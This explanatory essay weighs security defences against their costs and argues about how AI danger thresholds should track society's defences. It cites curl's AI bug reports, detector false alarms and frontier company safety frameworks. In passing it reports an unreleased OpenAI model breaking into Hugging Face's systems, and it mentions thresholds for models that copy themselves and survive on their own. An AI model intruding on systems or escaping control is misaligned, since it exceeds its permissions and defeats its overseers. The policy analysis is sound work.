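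Herley put American phishing losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents per online adult. If each of those adults had spent a minute a day studying web addresses to avoid phishing sites, their time would have been worth $15.9 billion a year. Banks refunded most stolen money, so the customers who made the effort would have gained little.

Americans reported losing $3 billion to business email compromise in 2025, which is 50 times Herley's figure for phishing but still less than a fifth of what his daily minute would cost. But the people who can prevent this fraud are mostly the few who make payments. If a clerk who earns $30 an hour spends ten minutes calling a supplier to confirm new bank details, the check costs $5. It would be absurd to have every employee spend ten minutes on every email, but the average reported loss is about $120,000, so checking requests to change bank details pays for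 itself if more than one in 24,000 is fraudulent.

Herley's comparison works for new advice, which can't save more than people currently lose. It is less reliable for precautions people already take, because current losses are low partly thanks to those precautions. If everyone stopped being careful, criminals would attack and succeed more often. Spam cost Americans far more than spammers earned, but switching off the filters would have made things worse.

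### curl stops paying for bug reports

AI can also flood an institution with work that somebody has to check. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, describes reports of security flaws that cited nonexistent functions and crashes that never happened. curl had offered money for reports because finding a flaw used to take skill and time. Once a chatbot could write a convincing report in seconds, the reward also attracted people who had found nothing. curl ended its bug bounty on 1 February 2026, so honest researchers lost their reward too.

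The bogus reports had almost disappeared by spring, according to Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026). The end of the bounty and better models may both have helped. A flood of mostly accurate reports replaced them, and these take longer to assess, at hours or days each. Many describe odd combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use.

By summer, curl's maintainers were so tired that the project accepted no vulnerability reports in July, as Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). Stenberg's weekly newsletter reports that about ten reports a day arrived for several days in October. On 5 November, an automated email from an Anthropic scanning service listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities, 44 of them low severity, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). curl had asked for the scan. Even at two hours each, 45 reports would take one person more than two working weeks.

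Since 26 October, curl has handled reports of low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public so that more people can help. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg admits that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw before users get the fix, and says he sees no way to avoid it. AI bug-finding should make curl safer in the long run, but for now it exposes curl's users to some extra risk.

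### A conference that wants to see its authors

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of the last two years. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes the worry that AI lets people write papers on important problems without understanding them. For 2027, each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work.

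STOC's public list still shows 1,665 papers, about twice as many as before, though there might have been more without the cap. The videos should last 20 to 30 minutes each, or 555 to 830 hours in total. Reviewers don't have to watch them, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

The video is better designed than a CAPTCHA in one way, because it demands more work from its intended targets than from everyone else. An author who understands the proof can explain it in an afternoon, while someone who got it from a chatbot may need weeks to learn it. But the video still puts good mathematicians who speak hesitant English at a disadvantage. Naming the authors may also lead reviewers to favour famous ones. STOC's call for papers lets authors ask for exceptions, and the organisers describe all the rules as experiments.

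A cap on submissions is blunter. ICLR, a machine-learning conference that received 60,000 submissions for 2027, allows most authors 20 papers each but limits newcomers to one. This stops a stranger from submitting 50 papers written with a chatbot, but it also forces a student with two good papers to hold one back, while a well-known professor can submit 20.

### Ten thousand false alarms for 99 clones

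Suppose 100 of every million calls to a bank use a cloned voice, and the bank buys a detector that catches 99% of clones and wrongly flags 1% of genuine callers. It catches 99 clones and flags 9,999 genuine callers. The share of alarms that are right is:

*b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)*

Here *b* is the share of calls that are clones, *r* is the share of clones caught and *f* is the false-alarm rate. With these figures, only about one alarm in 100 is right. Catching the last clone would hardly change this, but lowering the false-alarm rate would:

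| False-alarm rate | Genuine callers flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 50% |

The bank could also run the detector only when a caller wants to pay a new account. If that leaves 10,000 calls, 80 of them clones, the same detector catches about 79 clones and flags about 99 genuine callers. More than four in ten alarms are correct, and far fewer customers have to prove who they are. The bank misses the other 20 clones, but those callers weren't asking to pay anyone new.

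The harm from a false alarm depends on how the bank responds. Calling the customer back takes a few minutes, while freezing the account may stop a rent payment. People also learn to ignore alarms that are often false. In 2009 Herley found no evidence that browser warnings about faulty security certificates had ever saved anyone, since nearly all the warnings people saw concerned legitimate sites. Bank staff who have just wrongly doubted 100 customers may likewise check the next one less carefully.

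### Declined cards and accused students

Card payments show how common such mistakes can be. In *Solving the False Positives Problem in Fraud Prediction*, Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2018) cite estimates that only one in five payments flagged as fraud is fraudulent, and that about one customer in six had a valid payment declined in the previous year. Their system cut false positives by 54% on 1.85 million payments from a large bank, which suggests that much of this harm was avoidable. Most people whose card is declined can use another one, but a traveller with a single card and an empty fuel tank could be stranded.

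Software that detects AI-written text has wrongly flagged some groups' writing much more often than others'. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of them as AI-written, while making few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. The detectors flagged predictable wording, and people with a smaller vocabulary write more predictably. When the researchers had ChatGPT make the vocabulary richer, the share fell to about 12%, so a student could have reduced the risk of a false accusation by using AI.

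Newer detectors are better. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago found in 2025 that the best commercial detector wrongly flagged almost none of the longer human-written texts. But they didn't set out to test for bias against non-native writers, and even a low error rate can lead to many false accusations. If a university checks 60 essays per student using a detector with a 1% false positive rate, and the mistakes fall at random, 45% of honest students will face at least one false accusation. If the mistakes fall mostly on students with a certain writing style, fewer students will be falsely accused, but those students will be accused repeatedly.

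### Calls that nobody answers

Not answering calls from unknown numbers is an easy defence that works no matter how good a voice clone is. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, 80% of American adults said they didn't generally answer their mobile phone when an unknown number called. This was before voice cloning was cheap, so they had learned the habit from ordinary spam calls.

People who ignore calls from unknown numbers to avoid scams also miss calls from a hospital with test results or a school with a sick child. The response rate for Pew's telephone surveys fell from 36% in 1997 to 6% in 2018, and Pew suspected that automated calls were partly to blame. A son who has really been in an accident may have to borrow a stranger's phone, and his father may let the call go to voicemail. Signed caller ID wouldn't tell the father who was calling or why.

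### The liar's dividend

If anyone can make a convincing fake, a guilty person can dismiss a real recording as fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments that tested for it with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched a report of a real politician's scandal. Some then read an invented statement in which the politician falsely called the report fake, while others saw no response.

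When the report was in writing, the false claim raised support for the politician by an average of 0.17 to 0.21 standard deviations, depending on its wording. In the first experiment, it reduced the share of people who opposed the politician from about 44% to 32–34%. It had no clear effect against video in three of four tests. In the other, a statement from late 2022 that blamed the politician's opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations.

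The results for written reports are weak evidence about AI. Politicians called news stories fake long before deepfakes, and Schiff and colleagues found such claims only "at least as effective" as a simple denial. The video results are more relevant, but they date from 2021 and 2022, when most people had seen few good AI videos. In a newer experiment, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) found that people who had watched a real video rated the politician a better leader after a false claim that it was a deepfake than after an apology. The claim worked partly by convincing people that the video was fake. But apologising means admitting that the video is real, so this comparison probably makes lying look more useful than a comparison with silence would.

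Neither group found that a false claim directly lowered people's trust in the media. That is some evidence against the broader fear that such lies will make people stop believing anything.

In court, a false claim can help the person making it even if nobody believes it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the example of a military commander who, faced with a video of an unlawful order, says somebody cloned the audio. Prosecutors may still have to find the original file and pay an expert to examine it, and a witness may have to testify again.

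Cameras that digitally sign their recordings would help, but they would also make unsigned recordings more suspect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as the probability that a recording is fake even though it has passed a detector. Suppose there are 900 genuine recordings and 100 fakes, and the detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine recordings. Of the 865 that pass, ten are fake, so a liar can claim about a 1% chance that a given recording is fake. Now suppose cameras have signed 810 of the genuine recordings and the detector is the same. Among the unsigned recordings that pass, about 86 are genuine and ten are fake, so the chance rises to about 10%. Someone who filmed a beating on an old phone that can't sign recordings would then be harder to believe.

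### Who pays for too much protection

A defence is likely to be excessive when the people who choose it don't suffer its drawbacks. A website's owner can reduce bot traffic by adding puzzles that visitors have to solve. A bank that has to refund fraud victims has good reason to stop suspicious payments, but it may lose very little when it stops a genuine one.

Suppose a fraud costs the bank £1,000, and wrongly blocking a payment costs the bank £5 in staff time and the customer £50 in trouble. The bank saves money by blocking any payment with more than a 0.5% chance of being fraudulent. Among payments at that threshold, it blocks about 200 genuine ones for each fraud. If it had to bear the customer's £50 instead of its own £5, it would block only payments with more than a 4.8% chance of fraud. Competition may restrain the bank, since annoyed customers can leave, but few people know how often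 a bank blocks genuine payments before they join it. Regulators could publish that rate beside each bank's fraud losses.

People with the fewest alternatives lose the most from these mistakes. A customer with three cards hardly notices when one stops working. Non-native speakers are more likely than native speakers to have to defend an essay as their own work.

### Checks that nobody has to notice

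Some defences reduce both attacks and inconvenience. In the FIDO Alliance's *Passkey Index*, signing in took an average of 8.5 seconds with a passkey and 31.2 seconds with other methods. The figures come from companies that chose to offer passkeys, but the difference is large. Email filters and automatic browser updates also protect users without taking up their time, unless they go wrong.

Websites can replace a CAPTCHA with a check that runs unseen, for example by looking at how a visitor moves the mouse. Searles and colleagues found signs of an invisible CAPTCHA on 12 of the 200 popular websites they inspected. Invisible checks save time, but they require the website or its supplier to watch what visitors do. They can also misjudge someone who uses a screen reader or a privacy tool, and that person may see only a page that won't load. A visible puzzle gives people a chance to show they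 are human, so a website that hides its checks needs to offer another way in when they fail.

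## Should danger thresholds stay fixed or move with defences?

A danger threshold is a point at which an AI model triggers extra precautions, such as more testing, stronger safeguards or a ban on publishing its weights. People who argue about thresholds are often making different comparisons.

A fixed threshold is a level of ability or an amount of training computation that stays the same over time. A frontier threshold covers models close to the best of their time. A marginal threshold depends on how much a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. A defence threshold depends on how well society could currently withstand the model's misuse. The level view supports fixed thresholds for the worst dangers, and the gap view supports defence thresholds.

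Suppose a company finishes a model called Heron in 2026, after a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Heron can turn a newly published browser fix into a working attack in two days, which no free model can do yet. By 2028, several free models can do it, and the most advanced models are far ahead. Browser makers now deliver fixes within a day, but many water utilities still take a year to install one.

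| Threshold | Example of a rule | Heron in 2026 | Heron in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | More than 10²⁵ training operations | Over | Over |
| Frontier | Within six months of the best model | Over | Under |
| Marginal | Does something no free tool can do | Over | Under |
| Defence | Builds attacks before users get the fix | Over | Under for browsers, over for water utilities |

All four thresholds cover Heron when it is new, so a government's choice among them hardly matters at first. Two years later, the frontier and marginal thresholds no longer cover it, although it is still as dangerous to a water utility that has been slow to improve its defences.

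### Ability and computing power age differently

A fixed threshold on ability and a fixed threshold on computing stop covering the same models as algorithms improve. If better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given ability every nine months, as Pilz and colleagues found for image recognition, a company could train a model as capable as Heron in 2028 with about 5 × 10²⁴ operations. That model would fall under the 10²⁵ threshold.

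A threshold on ability has the opposite problem. Suppose it costs $5 million to train a model with some ability today, and a hobbyist can afford $5,000. If the cost falls 160-fold every four years, as the same image-recognition figures imply, hobbyists will reach the ability in about five and a half years, and the threshold will then cover them. If only the price of computing fell, halving every two years, they would need about 20 years to afford the number of operations that training takes today. A computing threshold therefore applies only to large companies for longer, but it misses more and more of the models that have the ability.

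Bernardi and colleagues warn that rules based on absolute capability could eventually apply to individual citizens, which they consider impractical and undesirable. They think rules based on relative performance may stay workable for longer, but only if society also adapts to the models those rules no longer cover.

Governments could keep lowering a computing threshold to catch smaller models. Puri estimated the computing needed for five ordinary uses of AI, including protein research, call-centre transcription and spam detection, and found that each needed more than any of the harmful campaigns he had simulated. A limit low enough to stop the simulated fraud would therefore block all five uses too.

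### The laws in Europe and California

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its number of users. The Commission can also amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

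California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Its strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which must publish a safety framework, follow it and explain any major change. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's technology department must recommend whether to update the law's definitions.

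Neither law ties its threshold to society's defences, but SB 53 does compare the information a model provides with what is already available elsewhere. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a large general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore can't rely on this exclusion just because a rival's chatbot already gives the same answers.

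Both laws leave many decisions about acceptable danger to the companies. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the companies' own frameworks were a foundation for these laws.

### What the companies have promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists several capability thresholds. One covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Another covers new kinds of weapon, and a model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. A footnote defines "otherwise" as a world where people have only the best AI models of 2023, so better AI released since then doesn't change the comparison.

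In the first version of the policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if it stopped while less careful companies continued, the world could become less safe. It admits that this situation hadn't arisen when it made the change.

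Anthropic still promises to delay a model that could automate AI research if the company has a clear lead over its competitors and can't make a strong case that the risk is contained. If all the competitors with such models have strong protections, Anthropic promises to match those protections and to delay its own model until it can. In other cases it may delay the model, but it hasn't promised to.

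OpenAI's April 2025 framework uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for judging how much a model helps with biological weapons. It also lets the company change its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that it would keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause.

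Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, the company's adoption of some protections may depend on whether other developers adopt them. Meta's February 2025 framework uses a marginal threshold. Its highest level applies to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model could fall below that level if another tool already made the same attack possible.

These clauses give the least careful developer a lot of influence. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that no common standard exists for releasing open-weight models, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. They add that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment against its own framework.

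### Thresholds that mention defences

OpenAI's threshold for critical hacking ability comes closer than most to one that moves with defences. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems". A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. If critical systems became much harder to attack, a model that would reach the threshold today might no longer do so.

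Meta's 2025 framework sets a similar threshold, based on automated attacks against a corporate network that follows best practices such as installing every patch. Both thresholds are defined against strong defences, which most hospitals and water utilities don't have. A model could fail against every well-defended target and still shut down a hospital that runs ten-year-old software.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* goes further. Under it, whether a capability is over the threshold depends on society's resilience at the time of release.

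A threshold's effect also depends on what crossing it triggers. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the critical hacking threshold. Two days later it released the model broadly, with stronger protections against harmful use, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). A broad release may be reasonable while OpenAI still controls access to Astra, but publishing the weights would give up that control. A sensible rule could therefore allow paid access to a model while forbidding publication of its weights.

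OpenAI's thresholds may soon change. The company said in August that it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It was making wider safety changes partly because another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

### Why a fixed threshold is hard to bend

A company can estimate the size of a training run before it starts, and outsiders can often estimate it roughly afterwards. If a fixed threshold is based on that size, a company with a profitable model to release has little to dispute. A threshold that moves with defences depends on many more disputable assumptions, such as how fast hospitals install patches or how many criminals would try an attack.

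Capability thresholds are less firm than they look, because someone has to judge whether a model has reached them. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. The assessment required more subjective judgement than the company wanted.

Anthropic has also rewritten its thresholds often, publishing nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. In October 2024, it turned a threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own into a "checkpoint" for further tests, because it had decided that reaching it didn't justify stronger protections. In May 2025, eight days before it first applied its stricter ASL-3 protections, it narrowed the list of insiders those protections had to guard against. Anthropic argued that dangerous use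 was more likely to come from customers who got round the safeguards than from the few employees able to steal a model.

Anthropic may have been right both times, since nobody could have written perfect thresholds in 2023. But outsiders can't easily tell a correction from a concession to commercial pressure. A fixed threshold protects against that pressure only if someone other than the company has to approve changes to it.

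Keeping a bad threshold is also harmful. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed. Letting regulators amend the threshold, as the European Commission can, is a reasonable compromise if they publish their reasons for each change.

### How small steps add up

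Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out the case for marginal risk in a 2024 paper, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They recommend six steps for judging the risk from an open model:

1. Identify the threat.
2. Estimate the risk without the model.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds risk.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the addition.
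6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

An analyst who worries that a model will write better phishing emails should first find out how many people already fall for ordinary ones, then check whether the better emails get past link checks and passkeys. This is much more useful than showing that the model can write a phishing email, which any chatbot can do. It also avoids restrictions that would protect nobody, such as withholding GPT-2 today.

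Comparing each new model with the tools already available works less well over a long series of releases. Suppose a rule allows each model to make a successful attack up to 15% more likely, and each one makes it 10% more likely. Every model passes, but an attack is 2.6 times as likely to succeed after ten releases as it was at the start, and 6.7 times as likely after 20. If the rule had compared each model with the tools available at the start, the second model would have failed, because the total increase would have been 21%.

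Two companies can also use each other as an excuse to release a dangerous model. Suppose both have a model that makes the same new attack possible. If either company releases its model, the other's adds almost no further danger, so each can truthfully say that holding back alone would achieve little. Both then release their models, and together they create the whole danger.

Using a fixed year as the baseline, as Anthropic does with 2023 and OpenAI does with 2021, deals with both problems, but the comparison gets harder to test over time. A trial needs a control group with only the old tools, and the internet now contains a lot of AI-written text, while search engines answer questions with AI. By 2030, researchers may have to guess how well people would have done with the internet of 2021.

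Anthropic's policy also sets some limits on marginal arguments. If the industry's overall risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead on the grounds that it adds little to that risk, it must compare its models with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors, must both approve. These requirements make a gradual rise in risk easier to notice, but Anthropic could still approve each step.

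### A defence threshold has to tighten too

A defence threshold can be written with the harm formula. If society will tolerate expected harm of at most *H_max*, a model with ability *a* is acceptable when:

*N × s(a, D) × d ≤ H_max*

The threshold is the highest *a* that meets this condition with today's defences *D*. It rises as defences improve, and it must fall if they weaken. Otherwise, a temporary improvement in defences would permanently justify more dangerous models.

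Defences do get worse. Repair times recently rose from 32 days to 43. For an attacker who needs two days to build an exploit, that increases the time available for attacks by more than a third, without any improvement in AI. In biology, the US government has proposed deep cuts to wastewater monitoring and has begun ending vaccine projects. If danger thresholds moved with defences, each of these changes would be a reason for more caution about AI.

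If defences weaken, a company that sells access to a model can limit some features to vetted customers. But as Özcan and colleagues stress, nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. A decision to publish weights should therefore depend on the weakest defences society is likely to have while the model is still useful to attackers. If a government buys respirators in 2027 and lets the stockpile run down by 2032, a model released because of the stockpile will still be available.

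If the threshold rises whenever defences improve, AI companies could also release more capable models each time, keeping expected harm near *H_max*. Hospitals that spend more on security would then end up no safer. A regulator could prevent this by lowering *H_max* over time.

AI companies have begun to talk about pace in similar terms. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) describes a brief "defender's window" in which AI can help defenders fix weaknesses before strong hacking ability becomes widely available. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow their progress so that risk prevention can keep up, and in November he proposed making this part of American law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve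 safety* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models for the same reason. A pause like this will be easier to end responsibly if people agree beforehand how to tell whether safety has caught up.

### Who would measure the defences?

Government institutes such as AISI and CAISI test AI models, but they don't routinely check whether hospitals install patches. Security companies, banks and health agencies hold much of the information about defences, and each collects it for its own reasons.

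| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time until users have a fix | How long known flaws stay open | A typical time hides targets that nobody patches |
| Share of DNA suppliers that screen orders | Whether a refused customer can go elsewhere | Some suppliers may screen badly |
| Fraud losses per million payments | Whether criminals are taking more | Losses appear late, and many victims never report them |
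| Exercises and test attacks | Whether people respond as planned | Staff who expect a test are more careful |

Patching is probably the easiest defence to measure independently. After Heartbleed, researchers scanned the internet and counted vulnerable servers without asking the owners. But a regulator should look at the targets that are slowest to patch as well as the typical one.

Disguised orders like the ones from MIT reveal more about DNA screening than a questionnaire does, because a supplier can have screening software and still fill a dangerous order. Regulators could repeat that test every few months without warning suppliers. Similarly, a hospital could practise restoring its records from a backup, which would reveal more than a written plan.

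Yearly statistics such as the FBI's arrive too late for some decisions, since open-weight models can catch up within months. Regulators would need monthly figures from banks, insurers and internet scans, even if they were less complete.

The body that measures defences should have no stake in the result. An AI company would benefit from a finding that defences are strong, and a security company from a finding that they are weak. A health ministry may not want to admit that its hospitals are exposed. An independent auditor with the legal power to demand data would be better than any of them. If an agency stops measuring a defence, the regulator should treat that defence as weak, so that nobody can loosen the threshold by cancelling a survey.

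### One possible rule

A workable rule could combine several kinds of threshold:

1. A fixed threshold triggers testing and public reporting. These duties are cheap enough that the threshold can stay simple and cautious.
2. For each serious danger, a regulator decides in advance which defences must be in place before anyone can publish the weights of a model with that ability, and how to measure them.
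3. The regulator compares the danger with a fixed year rather than with the latest release.
4. If defences weaken or the figures stop arriving, the regulator blocks new open releases, and companies limit risky features to vetted customers.

Suppose that in 2026 the rule had set two conditions for the open release of a model as capable at hacking as GLM-5.3. First, fixes for major software had to reach most users before an attacker could build an exploit. Second, hospitals, power companies and water utilities had to patch or isolate their exposed systems. Epoch AI's test attacks showed that Firefox would have failed the first condition, so the regulator would have blocked the release, though vetted defenders could still have used the model.

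That might have been too strict. Lambert saw little public evidence of new harm in the month after GLM-5.3's release, and a block would have kept the model from small security firms that need to run it on their own machines. But the regulator would have had to decide in August, before that evidence existed. An American or European rule also couldn't have stopped Z.ai from publishing the model in China. Software makers and utilities could still have used the measurements to see how far behind they were.

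By 2028, browsers might meet the condition. If the regulator also waited for every old security camera to meet it, it would never allow a release. The conditions should therefore cover targets where an attack could endanger lives, and leave most other losses to insurance and refunds.

For biology, the conditions might include a law that makes every DNA supplier screen orders, regular test orders that nearly all suppliers catch, and respirators for essential workers. No law described earlier meets the first condition yet. Open-weight models already outscore virologists on written tests, so the rule would come too late for that ability. The rule could still apply to models that make beginners much more successful in the laboratory, or that help experts design new agents.

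A regulator would also find *s* much harder to estimate for biology, because attacks are so rare that an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. When one successful attack could kill millions, an error that large could outweigh years of progress in screening. The regulator could review the conditions for hacking every few months, but it should keep those for biology fixed until surprise tests have shown that several independent defences work.
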